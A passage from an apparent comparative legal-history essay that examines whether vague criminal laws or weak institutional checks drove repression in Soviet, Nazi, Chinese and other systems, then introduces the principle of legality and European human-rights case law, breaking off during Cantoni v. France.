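A law can also be clear but impossible to obey. Gsovski describes a June 1934 statute on servicemen who fled abroad. Adult relatives who had known of the plan faced five to ten years in prison. Those who knew nothing but lived with the man or depended on him faced five years' exile in Siberia, so a wife could understand the law and still have no way to avoid the penalty.

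The deadliest instructions of the period were also quite explicit. In July 1937 Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the NKVD, issued Order No. 00447, which called for mass arrests and shootings and had panels called troikas decide cases outside the courts. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* finds the order remarkable for setting out the logic and procedure of the repression clearly and without euphemisms. Werth's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* counts over 1.5 million arrests and 690,000 death sentences in all NKVD operations between August 1937 and November 1938.

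The order suggests that the decision to repress came before any question of legal definition. The Hoover Institution's *The Great Terror* traces that decision to Stalin's expectation of war and to a wish to deprive a possible "fifth column" of its social base. The order is not a fair test of precise legislation, however, because it was secret, gave its targets no notice, and defined them vaguely as "anti-Soviet elements".

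### The Special Board

The institution that relied most openly on the idea of social danger was not a court. A decree of 10 July 1934 created an all-Union NKVD, which absorbed the political police. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Creation of the NKVD*, the decree also preserved the extrajudicial Special Board. Gsovski sets out its powers under the statutes of that year. It could:

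- exile people for up to five years to places on an NKVD list
- ban them for up to five years from capitals, large cities and industrial centres
- confine them in a labour camp for up to five years
- expel foreigners from the country

A further statute, of 5 November 1934, allowed the board to use these measures against people it "deemed socially dangerous", even if they were not guilty of any offence. No court had the right to interfere, and the only procedural rule Gsovski found required the board to state its reasons and the place and length of the exile or confinement.

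The order of events makes this weaker evidence against vague wording than it first appears. The July statute gave the board its power to exile and confine people four months before the phrase about social danger was introduced. The board would have been just as dangerous without the phrase, and perhaps more so, since the July statute did not specify whom the board could detain.

Events in the courts also suggest that the phrase mattered less than the body that applied it. In July 1946, the Supreme Court stopped courts from penalizing unconvicted people, but the Special Board kept that power. The ruling protected defendants in court but not people before the board, although both institutions had worked with much the same idea of danger.

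Still, the label was probably useful to the police. Shearer (2001), in *Social disorder, mass repression, and the NKVD during the 1930s*, describes mass operations in the mid-1930s against groups the police called "socially harmful". An officer who has to round up thousands of people quickly will find it easier to show that they belong to a suspect group than to prove what each of them did. So although the wording did not create the power, it may have made it easier to use.

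### The same codes in the ordinary courts

Soviet courts were not independent, but they did not always convict everyone the leadership might have wanted. The Supreme Court of the Russian republic confirmed only nine of 72 death sentences that a district court in Tiumen had passed by 1931. From the summer of 1933 until well into 1935, it also overturned bad convictions under the theft law of August 1932 "in droves", as Solomon puts it. Judges could therefore apply Soviet criminal law with some restraint, even in cases of great interest to the party. But Tiumen may well have been an unusually bad court, and we cannot tell from these examples how often higher courts corrected mistakes in general.

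Evidence from archives opened since then supports the same conclusion. Solomon (2015), in *Understanding the History of Soviet Criminal Justice*, reports that Stalin's more extreme extensions of the law and harshest punishments were hard to carry out because officials resisted them. But this resistance was limited. Solomon (1996), in *Soviet Criminal Justice Under Stalin*, describes investigators, prosecutors and judges as subordinate to political leaders at every level, and argues that Stalin had made criminal law a reliable tool by the end of his life, largely by centralizing power over it. Rachinsky (2019) adds that party leaders had been deciding some punishments before trial since the first show trials, in which Lenin took part.

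Around 1937, Soviet courts became much harsher and then somewhat more careful under largely the same code, which is close to a natural experiment. In Solomon's (1987) figures, apparently for accidents on water transport, courts imprisoned 62.6% of those they convicted in 1936 and 82.3% in 1937, and the share who got three years or more rose from 21.2% to 43.8%. In 1938 the leadership turned against false denunciations, and a new law let the USSR Supreme Court review cases from any court. Before that, it could review only cases that the republics' supreme courts had already heard, and only if the chief prosecutor's office asked it to. The court later corrected some of the convictions from the terror.

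Stalin did not need to amend Article 58 to start or stop the terror, so changes in wording can hardly explain this rise and fall. The pattern is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for the institutional explanation, although the "institution" that changed was mostly the will of the leadership.

Moving cases to a court did not help much if the court was weak. *Special Collegium Activities on Certain Categories of Cases (1934–1938)* (Shkarevsky, 2024) describes panels that the authorities set up inside the regular courts to try moving state crimes from non-judicial bodies to judges. According to Solomon, the panel in Smolensk had no budget to pay witnesses and held hearings in a hallway. Some members of the court complained that the panel was a dumping ground for their less competent colleagues.

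### Germany and Danzig

Nazi Germany adopted an analogy clause on 28 June 1935. Courts could punish an act that no statute covered if it deserved punishment according to both the basic idea of a criminal statute and "sound popular feeling". They then applied the statute whose basic idea fitted best. The method resembled the Soviet one, with popular feeling in place of social danger.

The Reichsgericht, the highest ordinary court, used the clause fairly sparingly. It tended to refuse analogy where the legislature had knowingly left conduct unpunished, the limit Estrin had proposed for Soviet courts in 1922. But it reached some notorious results without analogy. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 banned extramarital intercourse between Jews and citizens "of German or related blood". In December 1936 the Reichsgericht ruled that "intercourse" included other sexual acts, and presented this as ordinary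 interpretation.

Judges could combine broad laws. In 1942 a special court in Nuremberg tried Leo Katzenberger, the former head of the city's Jewish community, for an alleged affair with a non-Jewish woman. Both denied it. The race law allowed only imprisonment, so the court also applied a September 1939 decree against people who exploited the conditions of war to commit crimes. This decree allowed a death sentence if "sound popular feeling" demanded one, and the court sentenced Katzenberger to death.

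The Katzenberger case suggests that the wording was neither the sole cause of the repression nor irrelevant to it. The court convicted him under named offences, so repealing the analogy clause would have made no difference. But the same vague phrase had spread to another law, a decree under which the choice between prison and death depended on it. A court determined to kill Katzenberger might have found another way, but the decree made it much easier.

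The police had even more freedom. An emergency decree of February 1933 let the Gestapo hold people in "protective custody" without trial, and it sometimes did so after a court had acquitted them. A Prussian law of February 1936 barred administrative courts from reviewing the Gestapo's orders. After that, the Gestapo's position was much like that of the Soviet Special Board.

Danzig, now Gdańsk, was a self-governing city whose constitution the League of Nations guaranteed. In August 1935 its Nazi-led government copied the German clause by decree. Opposition parties complained to the League, which asked the Permanent Court of International Justice for an advisory opinion. On 4 December the court advised, by nine votes to three, that the decrees violated the city's constitution. It reasoned that people could no longer know from the law whether an act was an offence, because this now depended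 on how a prosecutor and a judge saw the situation. The court also thought that sound popular feeling would vary from person to person.

The Danzig government withdrew the decrees in early 1936, a rare case of a court defeating an analogy clause. But it continued to persecute its opponents, banning the Social Democrats later that year and the Centre Party in 1937. The court's opinion may have protected some defendants from conviction by analogy, but not from a government that controlled the police and could ban their parties.

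### Denmark, England and Scotland

Denmark has had an analogy clause since 1866, longer than the Soviet Union existed, and mostly under democratic governments. Danish lawyers usually describe convictions by analogy as rare, though this is a professional impression rather than a count. It is hard to find anyone who blames the clause for a pattern of political or arbitrary convictions.

Danish law had an analogy clause in 1941, but the authorities carried out the best-known arbitrary detentions in modern Danish history without needing to use it. In June of that year, under German occupation, the Danish police arrested several hundred communists at Germany's request, with no proper legal basis. Two months later, parliament passed a statute that banned communist activity and authorized the internments after the fact.

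Denmark's restraint might also come partly from the wording. An act that is "entirely comparable" to a named crime has to be much closer to it than an act that merely "resembles" the crime in the most similar article. Denmark is therefore evidence that an analogy clause can be fairly harmless in a country with independent courts, but not that every such clause would be.

English judges have punished unlisted acts through the common law, the body of law that courts develop from case to case. In *Shaw v DPP* (1961) the House of Lords, then the highest court, voted four to one to uphold a man's conviction for conspiracy to corrupt public morals. He had published a directory of prostitutes, though prostitution itself was legal. Viscount Simonds claimed that the courts had a "residual power" to protect the moral welfare of the state. Lord Reid dissented, arguing that Parliament should decide such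 questions.

Shaw could reasonably have complained that he had no notice of this charge, and a Soviet judge of the 1920s would have recognized Simonds's reasoning. But the aftermath was quite different from the Soviet one, as criticism led to limits on the charge. The government assured Parliament in 1964 that prosecutors would not use it to get around the defences in obscenity law. In *Knuller v DPP* (1972), the House of Lords refused to overrule *Shaw* and upheld convictions over contact advertisements for gay men, although Parliament had partly legalized sex between men in 1967. But the judges also said that courts had no power to create new offences. These limits came too late to help Shaw and did not save the *Knuller* defendants from conviction.

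Scotland's High Court of Justiciary went further, long claiming a "declaratory power" to treat obviously harmful conduct as criminal even if nobody had prosecuted it before. Modern judges preferred to describe new cases as examples of old crimes. In *Khaliq v HM Advocate* (1983), two Glasgow shopkeepers had sold children glue with containers for sniffing it. No statute banned such sales, but the court held that they could amount to the existing common-law crime of causing real injury. In England, Parliament dealt with the problem by statute in 1985.

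In *Khaliq*, as in the Soviet motor transport workers' case, a court extended an old rule to conduct that most people would already have thought wrong. The Scottish shopkeepers had independent judges and defence lawyers who could contest the charge, but they had no clearer notice than the Soviet workers that their conduct was criminal.

Judge-made crimes in Scotland also have a worse history. In 1793 the same High Court tried Thomas Muir, a lawyer who campaigned to extend the right to vote, for the common-law crime of sedition. The presiding judge chose the jurors from a list, and several belonged to an association hostile to Muir. They convicted him, the court sentenced him to fourteen years' transportation to Australia, and he had no appeal. The basic method of defining crimes was similar in 1793 and 1983, so Muir and the shopkeepers must have been treated differently mainly because of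 politics, jury selection and the possibility of appeal.

### What the combinations suggest

| Case | Wording | Check on the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet courts, 1922–58 | Analogy clause and catch-all state crimes | Higher courts under party control | Severe abuse, with some reversals |
| NKVD Special Board, from 1934 | "Socially dangerous" people | No review by courts | Exile and camps without a proven crime |
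| Soviet theft decree, 1947 | Precise | Higher courts, but no power to soften the policy | Mass imprisonment for petty theft |
| Germany, 1935–45 | Analogy clause and broad named crimes | Compliant courts, and police outside their control | Severe abuse, mostly without analogy |
| Danzig, from 1936 | Analogy clause withdrawn | International court with no control over the police | Continued persecution |
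| Denmark, since 1866 | Narrow analogy clause | Independent courts | Apparently rare use and little abuse |
| England, from 1961 | Judge-made morals offence | Independent courts, Parliament and press | Some unfair convictions, then limits |
| Scotland, 1793 | Judge-made sedition | Hand-picked jury and no appeal | Political punishment |
| Scotland, 1983 | Judge-made crime of real injury | Independent courts and appeal | Weak notice, but no mass abuse |

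These cases suggest that an analogy clause is not enough to cause mass repression, since Denmark has one. They also suggest that mass repression does not require vague wording, since the Soviet government imprisoned hundreds of thousands of people under a precise decree. Every case of severe abuse in the table involved weak or absent checks on those in power.

These cases do not show that wording has no effect. The comparison is small, and the cases were chosen because they are well known, so dramatic abuses are probably overrepresented. Wording and institutions also tend to change together. A government that wants few limits on its power may write vague laws and weaken its courts at the same time, while Denmark has both careful courts and a carefully worded clause. This makes it hard for historians to tell how much each contributed.

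The two causes could plausibly also work together. A judge who wants to acquit can use a clear statute as an argument, and may get away with it if the regime cares about appearing lawful. A vague statute takes this argument away. Vague wording probably made little difference before a troika, but it could have mattered to some of the Soviet judges who tried to resist harsh policies. On this account, precise wording helps only where judges already have some power to check repression, and vague wording weakens that power.

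The comparison is better evidence about mass terror than about milder arbitrary punishment. Independent courts limited the damage without preventing it. Shaw was not tried by a troika or sent to a camp, but he still went to prison on a charge he could hardly have foreseen.

### Using this history against modern laws

Critics of modern vague laws often cite the Soviet example. *The Soviet Legacy* (Johnson's Russia List) argues that early Bolshevik law still has influence today. It describes the analogy principle, like the idea of a "socially dangerous person", as convenient for the authorities. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger claim that the wording caused the repression.

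Harvey Silverglate's *Three Felonies a Day* (2009) similarly argues that US federal criminal statutes are so vague that prosecutors could charge almost any busy professional with something. In the foreword, Alan Dershowitz recalls a boast attributed to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, that he could find a crime for any man he was shown.

American defendants have an independent judge and jury, which Beria's victims lacked, and that is a good reason to expect far less abuse. It does not fully answer Silverglate's complaint, however, because most American defendants plead guilty and never have a trial. A prosecutor who threatens a long sentence under a broad statute may therefore get a conviction without any court testing the statute's limits.

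William Stuntz's *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) traces prosecutors' power largely to the breadth and number of criminal statutes, which let them choose among several charges for the same conduct. On this view, replacing one vague offence with ten clear ones could leave a prosecutor with at least as much discretion. The 1920s campaign against home brewers fits this argument fairly well, because so many peasants were breaking a clear law that the police did not need a vague one to charge them.

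## What happened after analogy was abolished?

The Soviet Union abolished analogy in 1958, but China adopted it in 1979 and kept it until 1997. China is probably the best place to see what repeal changes, because Chinese lawyers debated the clause openly and then watched what courts did without it. Before repeal, the courts had seldom used analogy openly. They had more often punished unlisted acts by stretching named offences, and they continued to do so after 1997, although defendants could now base their arguments on a statute.

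### Analogy with permission

China's first criminal code took effect on 1 January 1980. Its analogy clause, Article 79, required the Supreme People's Court to approve each use, a safeguard the Soviet codes had lacked. Berman and colleagues read it as a compromise in a dispute much like the Soviet one of the late 1930s.

Zhang Mingkai (1987) defended analogy in *关于类推的几个问题* and set out the conditions for using it. The act had to fall outside every article of the criminal law, even on a generous reading, and be harmful enough to count as a crime. The court could not invent an offence or choose a penalty freely. Most scholars thought that only the conduct could differ from the article applied by analogy, while the type of offender, the state of mind and the interest harmed had to match. Zhang wanted to relax this requirement for the type of offender, because economic reform now let private individuals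 do work that only state and collective enterprises had done.

The article's main example is a farmer named Chen, who took on a job building a brick bridge with his family. When villagers dug out the earth that had supported the arch during construction, they saw that the bridge might fall and told him. He glanced at it and did nothing, and it collapsed and killed five people. The code's provision on serious workplace accidents covered only the staff of enterprises and public institutions, so it did not apply to a family. Zhang thought analogy was the only way to convict him. But the code also punished negligent homicide, so it is not obvious that there was a gap here, or in the case of the Soviet drivers of 1950.

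Courts rarely used the clause. Sakaguchi's *中国刑法における罪刑法定主義の命運* (2001), a Japanese study of the Chinese debate, cites an incomplete count from the 1990s of just over 70 analogy cases since 1980. They involved about ten types of offence, mostly against marriage and the family. The approval requirement also had some effect, since Zhang reports that the Supreme People's Court turned down local courts that wanted to punish fairly harmless acts.

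### Ways around Article 79

The approval procedure was slow, and courts could avoid it by claiming that an existing article already covered the act. Zhang complains about judges who did this when defendants had robbed people of their guns. The code had one article on snatching guns and another on robbery, but the robbery article protected property and persons, not public security. Some judges applied the first article and others the second, all without seeking approval.

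The Supreme People's Court also extended an offence beyond its wording. The code punished anyone who knowingly married or lived with the spouse of a serving soldier, but did not mention affairs. In 1985 the court circulated four model cases and told lower courts to apply the article directly to long affairs that broke up a soldier's marriage. Chen Zexian (1996), in *刑法修改中的罪刑法定问题*, objected that this was analogy without its safeguards. Unlike an approval under Article 79, which decided a single case, an instruction like this applied to every similar case in the country.

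The court issued many such instructions. In *最高审判机关刑事司法解释工作回顾与思考*, a review, Zhang Jun (1991), an official of the court, counted 152 written interpretations of criminal law and procedure between 1980 and October 1990. Half of them (76) dealt with convictions and penalties. These 76 general rulings, issued over eleven years, slightly outnumber the analogies the court seems to have approved in about fifteen.

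Some of the rulings had severe effects. The code set a maximum of three years in prison for making or selling obscene books and pictures, but the court told judges to treat large or serious cases as speculation, an offence that by then carried the death penalty. In 1985 it and the chief prosecutor's office also told courts to punish as embezzlers officials who borrowed public money for their own use. Zhang Jun, who generally approved of filling gaps in this way, concedes that this ruling had no basis in law. The legislature did not create a separate offence for such borrowing until 1988.

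Defendants could not always have read these rulings. Between 1985 and 1990, the court issued 90 of them and published 51 in its gazette. Judges followed the rulings but normally did not cite them, so a judgment could seem to rest on an article that did not fit the defendant at all.

### The argument over repeal

Lawyers debated Article 79 throughout the 1980s. Zhang Mingkai defended it by arguing that the harmfulness of an act changes with society, while a code has to stay fairly stable. Zhang thought no legislature could ever close that gap, so analogy would be necessary for as long as criminal law existed. Others defended the clause only as a temporary aid to an unfinished code, as many Soviet lawyers had in the 1920s.

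The crackdown of June 1989 interrupted work on a new code, and the debate resumed in 1993. By then, most of those who had called analogy temporary wanted to abolish it at once. At the criminal lawyers' annual conference in 1994, immediate abolition became the dominant view for the first time since the founding of the People's Republic.

The few remaining defenders of analogy had a better argument than their numbers suggest. According to Sakaguchi, the most determined of them, Hou Guoyun, thought the count of about 70 cases proved little because officials had dealt with other unlisted acts through administrative penalties, stretched readings of existing articles, and court interpretations. Hou guessed that the total might have passed 7,000 if they had followed the analogy procedure. He also argued that every country punishes some unlisted acts, whether by broad interpretation, as in Germany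 and Japan, or by new precedents, as in England and America. In his view, Article 79 at least made Chinese judges ask for approval first, and without it they would punish the same acts without asking anyone.

Abolitionists such as Hu Yunteng replied that broad interpretation differed from analogy, and that the legislature could keep up with new crimes because its Standing Committee met every two months. They also replied that Article 79 itself encouraged the evasion Hou described, because judges who knew that an act could be criminal without a statute had little reason to respect the limits of any article.

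The two sides also disagreed about who needed protection. Hou thought that only people who acted against their conscience had anything to fear, and that victims deserved more concern than defendants. This argument works reasonably well for careless bridge builders but much less well for traders, as Chen points out in discussing speculation. People can use ordinary morality to judge whether they are behaving like hooligans, but not to judge whether a resale is legal when economic policy changes every year.

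### The code of 1997

The National People's Congress adopted a new code on 14 March 1997, which took effect on 1 October. Article 3 replaced the analogy clause with the principle of legality. The English text of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (1997) bars courts from convicting or punishing anyone for an act that the law does not "expressly" define as criminal. Under Article 12, the law in force at the time of the act applies unless the new code is more lenient. Article 12 mattered because a 1983 decision had raised the penalties for several violent crimes and applied them to acts committed before it.

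The code kept social harm in its definition of crime. Article 13 lists the interests that crimes endanger, from state security to private property, and ends with any other act that "endangers society and is punishable according to law". The same article excludes acts "clearly of minor importance and little harm". With Article 79 gone, a court could no longer treat an unlisted act as a crime just because it harmed society, but could still acquit someone because their act did little harm.

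The drafters also tried to break up the catch-all offences, which Chinese lawyers call "pocket offences". The best known were speculation and hooliganism. By Chen's account, official interpretations had divided speculation into eight types of conduct and hooliganism into 19. Cai, an official of the legislature, writes in *China's Major Reform in Criminal Law* that the new code split speculation into several narrower offences and replaced hooliganism with four: molesting women, organized sexual activity, group fights and provoking trouble. Cai expected the changes to limit judges' discretion greatly.

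Two of the replacement offences were still broad. One was provoking trouble, now usually translated as "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". The other was illegal business operations, in Article 225. The article's first two items covered trading in restricted goods without a licence and dealing in import and export permits, but the third covered any other illegal business that seriously disrupted the market.

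### Currency fraud, 1998

The first important gap in the new code appeared in less than a year. Its drafters had left out illegal currency trading and the use of false documents to buy foreign currency from banks. They had reason to think these acts were becoming harmless, since China had relaxed its currency controls in December 1996. Then the Asian financial crisis began. In the first half of 1998, China's reserves barely grew despite a large trade surplus, and officials blamed currency fraud for part of the shortfall.

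On 29 December 1998 the Standing Committee made fraudulent currency purchases a crime and brought illegal currency trading under Article 225. When a new danger appears, the principle of legality requires a new statute before anyone is punished, but the Supreme People's Court had told courts four months earlier to punish both acts. Li Guoru and Zhang Wen (1999), in *刑法实施应贯彻罪刑法定原则*, describe the Court's interpretation of 28 August, which relied on the open third item of Article 225. It covered, for example, illegal trades of more than $200,000 and companies that helped others to buy more than $5 million with false papers.

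Li and Zhang Wen call this analogy under another name, and take the December statute as evidence that the legislature agreed. They also argue that an item covering "other" illegal business is not an express provision in the sense of Article 3, so no court should convict under it until the legislature has explained what it includes. This would rightly leave the decision to the legislature, but it would help the trader only if the explanation came before the trade, and they say little about that.

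They do not blame only the judges. The Standing Committee had the power to interpret statutes but had issued almost no separate interpretations of criminal law since 1949. Court officials said at conferences that they would rather not do the legislature's work. Hu Yunteng had been right that the legislature could act within months, but that did not mean courts would wait for it.

### The fake anthrax letters, 2001

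On 18 October 2001 Xiao Yongling, a 27-year-old man from the outskirts of Shanghai, posted two envelopes of white powder, one to the city government and one to a television station. Real anthrax letters had been killing people in the United States that month. Xiao's powder was a drying agent from food packaging. A Shanghai court convicted him under Article 114 of endangering public security by dangerous means and sentenced him to four years in prison, a heavier sentence because he had served time for theft within the previous five years.

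Chinese newspapers reported the sentence on 20 December. On 29 December the Standing Committee passed the third amendment to the code, which created a specific offence of planting fake explosive, poisonous, radioactive or infectious material, or spreading invented terrorist threats. The offence carries up to five years in prison if the act seriously disrupts public order, and more if the consequences are serious.

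Zhou Shaohua (2003) argues in *罪刑法定在刑事司法中的命运* that Xiao had committed no crime under the law of October 2001. Article 114 named arson, breaching dikes, explosions and poisoning, followed by "other dangerous means". Scholars agreed that these other means had to be about as dangerous as the four named. Harmless powder cannot infect anyone, so it did not meet this standard. According to press reports, the court found that Xiao had endangered "social stability" but convicted him of endangering public security, a different concept. The articles on public disorder fitted better, but they applied only to people who gathered a crowd.

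The amendment supports Zhou's reading because it placed hoaxes next to crowd disturbances rather than arson. It does not fully prove that reading, since legislatures sometimes pass a specific offence only to remove doubt. But the words "dangerous means" would seem to lose their meaning if they included means that are not dangerous.

The court probably gained little by stretching Article 114, apart from punishing one man. The legislature was about to act anyway, and its new offence allowed a four-year sentence, though Article 12 rules out applying it to a letter sent before the offence existed. If the court had acquitted Xiao, one hoax would have gone unpunished. Zhou thinks a society must sometimes accept this, because a court can only acquit when there is a gap in the law, and the legislature can then respond to it.

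Hou's warning from the 1990s fits this case closely. Under Article 79, the Shanghai court would have had to admit that no article covered the letters and ask Beijing for approval. Zhou doubts that a fake germ was "most similar" to a real one in the legal sense, because the two harm different interests. On that view, Beijing should have refused. After the repeal, the trial court could present the same analogy as ordinary interpretation. Zhou still thinks the repeal was right, but warns that hidden analogy is more dangerous than the regulated kind.

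Zhou also compares Xiao with Liu Haiyang, a student at Tsinghua University who burned five bears at Beijing Zoo with caustic soda and sulphuric acid in early 2002. Most legal experts thought no article clearly covered this, and prosecutors declined to approve his arrest. The cases differ in many ways, but Zhou suspects the public found it easier to forgive a gifted student than a former thief. Such feelings are more likely to influence a court that looks beyond the statute for reasons to convict.

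### Illegal business operations

Article 225 has grown mainly through its open-ended item, which became the fourth in 1999 when the legislature added an item on unlicensed securities, futures and insurance business. The Supreme People's Court, often together with the chief prosecutor's office, has applied the article to price gouging during the 2003 SARS epidemic, to shops that ran fake card purchases to give customers cash (2009), and to firms that deleted online posts for a fee (2013). Lawyers can use these interpretations to advise clients about the acts they describe, but can't tell from them whether a new business model will be covered. A court, rather than the legislature, decides when to extend the list.

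The Supreme People's Court has also narrowed the open item. In April 2011 it told lower courts that if no interpretation covered a type of business, they had to refer the question to it, level by level, before applying the item. This nearly restores Article 79's approval requirement for a single offence. It suggests that the court had come to see the item as a kind of analogy clause that needed a similar check.

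Abolishing analogy did not always prevent wrongful convictions. Wang Lijun, a farmer in Inner Mongolia, bought corn from his neighbours without a grain licence and sold it to a state depot, making about 6,000 yuan (under $1,000). In April 2016 a local court gave him a one-year suspended sentence for illegal business operations. He did not appeal, but the case caused an outcry and the Supreme People's Court ordered a retrial. A higher local court acquitted him in February 2017.

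The Supreme People's Court reasoned that the open item covers only conduct that is about as harmful as the listed conduct and that needs criminal punishment. Wang, a corn dealer, had broken a licensing rule but had helped farmers to sell their corn. The court later made the acquittal a guiding case, which lower courts are supposed to consult. Courts had once used social harm to punish acts that the code did not list, but in this case the lack of sufficient harm was a reason to acquit. The correction still depended on publicity and the attention of the country's highest court, which most people with a suspended sentence do not get.

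The filter in Article 13 is less reliable when an offence has precise limits. Zhao Chunhua ran a balloon-shooting stall in Tianjin with air guns. Six of them were powerful enough to count as firearms under a police standard she had never heard of. In December 2016, a court sentenced her to three and a half years in prison. On appeal a month later, the judges accepted that she posed little danger but upheld the conviction. They only shortened the sentence slightly and suspended it.

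### Picking quarrels and provoking trouble

Article 293 lists four kinds of conduct: beating people at will, chasing or insulting them, taking or damaging property, and causing serious disorder in a public place. Courts convict thousands of people under it every year, many of them for ordinary violence. Qualifiers such as "at will" and "serious" are vague, and so is the idea of a public place.

In July 2013 the Supreme People's Court and the chief prosecutor's office issued an interpretation that defined the offence more precisely. It set thresholds for injuries and for the value of property, and normally excluded quarrels over family matters, neighbours or debts. Its examples of public places included stations, hospitals, shopping centres and parks.

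Less than two months later, the same two bodies issued another interpretation, this one about the internet. It applied the part of Article 293 about public places to people who knowingly spread false information online, if this caused serious public disorder. Yang Xufeng (2015), in *反思与重塑*, asks which of the two texts a reader should believe, since a website has little in common with a park. Zhang Mingkai, who had defended analogy in 1987, was among those who doubted that this was still interpretation. By then he had become a leading advocate of banning analogy, including analogy disguised as interpretation.

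Yang draws a different conclusion. Scholars who oppose analogy have proposed at least seven tests for telling it apart from broad interpretation, and they still disagree about whether a tractor that carries passengers is a "car". (The Russian supreme court had faced almost the same question in 1963.) Yang thinks judges often choose the result first and then call it interpretation, so it would be more honest to permit some analogy and argue about its limits. Yang describes the practice well, but the remedy seems risky. Defendants can now hold a court to the words of a statute, and they would lose much of that argument if the court only had to stay within the statute's purpose.

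Picking quarrels has also become a common charge against critics of the government. In December 2015 a Beijing court gave the lawyer Pu Zhiqiang a suspended sentence of three years over seven social media posts, partly on this charge. Zhang Zhan, who had filmed in Wuhan at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, was sentenced to four years in December 2020 and, according to Reporters Without Borders, another four in September 2025. Police have also used the charge for false news written with AI. Precise thresholds for injuries and property do not protect these defendants, because their cases depend on whether words caused "serious disorder".

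Zhu Zhengfu, a lawyer on China's national political advisory body, proposed abolishing the offence in 2022 because its vague elements invite selective enforcement. Xiao Shengfang, a lawyer in the legislature, made a similar proposal in 2023. Most of the violence and damage the offence covers would still be punishable under other articles. The twelfth amendment to the code, passed in December 2023, left the offence unchanged.

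### Social danger in Russia and central Europe

Russia's 1996 criminal code bans analogy in Article 3 and defines a crime in Article 14 as a socially dangerous act that the code prohibits. As in China, the article that defines crime also contains a harm filter.

Russian courts have still stretched broad offences, as Chinese courts have. In February 2012 members of the punk group Pussy Riot performed a protest song in a Moscow cathedral. No criminal statute then covered insults to religious feelings, so prosecutors charged three of them with hooliganism motivated by religious hatred, and a court sentenced each to two years in prison. As in the Xiao case, the legislature created a specific offence after the convictions, making it a crime in June 2013 to insult religious feelings in public. Mishina, a Russian legal scholar, blames early Soviet law for teaching judges to defend the state ahead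 of its citizens. That may be part of the explanation, but Russian judges in 2012 also had their own reasons to please the government.

Poland never had a general analogy clause in its criminal code. Its interwar code of 1932, which stayed in force under communism until 1969, defined crime formally. The code of 1969 added social danger to the definition, and the present code of 1997 replaced it with "social harmfulness". Under Article 1, a prohibited act is not an offence if its social harmfulness is negligible. Article 115 lists what judges must weigh, including the interest harmed, the size of the damage, the way the offender acted, and the offender's motive and intent. The list leaves out the offender's past and character, which Soviet courts had used as evidence of danger. Polish judges can still be too lenient or too strict, but an appeal court can check their decisions against the list.

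The Czech Republic went furthest. Its 1961 criminal code required an act to be dangerous to society, and excluded acts whose danger was negligible. The code that took effect in 2010 has a formal definition of crime instead. It mentions social harm only in a separate principle, which says the state should use criminal law only for socially harmful acts that other branches of law cannot deal with adequately.

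Czech defendants soon argued that this principle was the old filter under a new name. In January 2013 the country's Supreme Court largely rejected that argument. It held that an act meeting the statutory definition is normally a crime, and that courts may decline to punish it only in exceptional cases, where the act is less serious than the mildest ordinary examples of the offence. The ruling makes acquittals more predictable, but leaves judges less room to help someone like the Tianjin stallholder.

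Some Soviet ideas of harm also survived in individual offences, where a general ban on analogy did not affect them, as the European Court of Human Rights found in *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009). In Poland and the Czech Republic, however, the general concept now almost entirely favours the accused.

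## What does the principle of legality require?

The principle of legality allows the state to punish people only under a law that was clear and in force when they acted. European criminal lawyers had worked out this principle by 1801, and Soviet and Chinese legislators adopted it when they abolished analogy. Courts in Europe and the United States now enforce it, and sometimes strike down laws or overturn convictions because a law was too vague. But they tolerate a good deal of vagueness, especially in rules for businesses, so the principle limits harm standards in AI law less than its wording suggests.

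### From Beccaria to four requirements

In *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese writer Cesare Beccaria argued that only legislators could set punishments, because only they represented society as a whole. Judges, he said, should decide only whether the defendant's act fitted the law. He thought that judges who consulted the "spirit" of the law would follow their own moods and prejudices, and that the same court would punish the same act differently from one year to the next.

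Beccaria thought the harm an act did to society was the only true measure of a crime's seriousness. But he wanted the legislature to judge that harm in advance and in general terms, so that a court would not have to judge it afterwards for a particular defendant. Under a purely material definition of crime, the court has to make that judgment.

The German jurist Paul Johann Anselm Feuerbach put the principle into Latin in an 1801 textbook. Lawyers usually shorten it to *nullum crimen, nulla poena sine lege* (no crime and no punishment without law). Feuerbach's main reason was deterrence. He thought criminal law worked by psychological pressure, since people will avoid a crime if they expect the punishment to outweigh the pleasure, and a threat they have never heard of cannot deter them. On this view, legality helps the state as well as the accused. The argument is weaker against vague laws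 than against secret ones, because a vague threat may deter people very well. But it also deters them from harmless acts that they fear a court might punish.

Modern lawyers usually divide the principle into four requirements:

- **Written law:** a court needs a legal text, and cannot convict someone on custom or its own sense of justice, as Soviet courts did before 1922.
- **No retroactivity:** the law must have been in force at the time of the act.
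- **No analogy against the accused:** a court may not extend an offence to acts that merely resemble it. It may still use analogy to help a defendant.
- **Sufficient clarity:** people must be able to tell from the law what it forbids.

The requirement of clarity matters most for harm standards. A statute that said only "whoever endangers society shall go to prison" would meet the principle's other requirements and still leave every decision to the judge. It would be written and apply only to future acts, and courts would never need to extend it by analogy because it would already cover everything.

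### The European test

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment for an act that was not an offence when the person committed it. According to the *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, states cannot suspend this right even in wartime. The right also includes a ban on extending offences by analogy. The court does not require offences to be written in statute, since it counts judges' rulings as law and accepts the common-law crimes of countries like the United Kingdom.

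The court considers a law clear enough if a person could foresee the legal consequences of an act, even if they need to read earlier court rulings and take legal advice to do so. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), a Jehovah's Witness challenged his conviction for "proselytism", an offence that a 1938 Greek law defined very broadly. The court found the offence clear enough under Article 7 because published Greek rulings had explained it, but ruled that the conviction violated his freedom of religion.

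The leading case on legal advice is the European Court of Human Rights' *Cantoni v. France* (1996). In 1988, at the urging of local pharmacists, the French authorities prosecuted Michel Cantoni, a supermarket manager, for selling products including vitamin C, surgical alcohol, hydrogen peroxide and mineral supplements. French law let only pharmacists sell "medicinal products", which it defined as anything presented for treating or preventing disease, or given to people to restore or change how their bodies work. A court fined Cantoni 10,000 francs.

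Cantoni had good reason to complain, because French appeal courts disagreed about whether the same kinds of goods were medicines. The Douai court treated vitamin C as a medicine in April 1987 but not in February 1988, though the French government replied that the concentrations may have differed. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time examined cases before the European Court of Human Rights did, found a violation by fifteen votes to nine.

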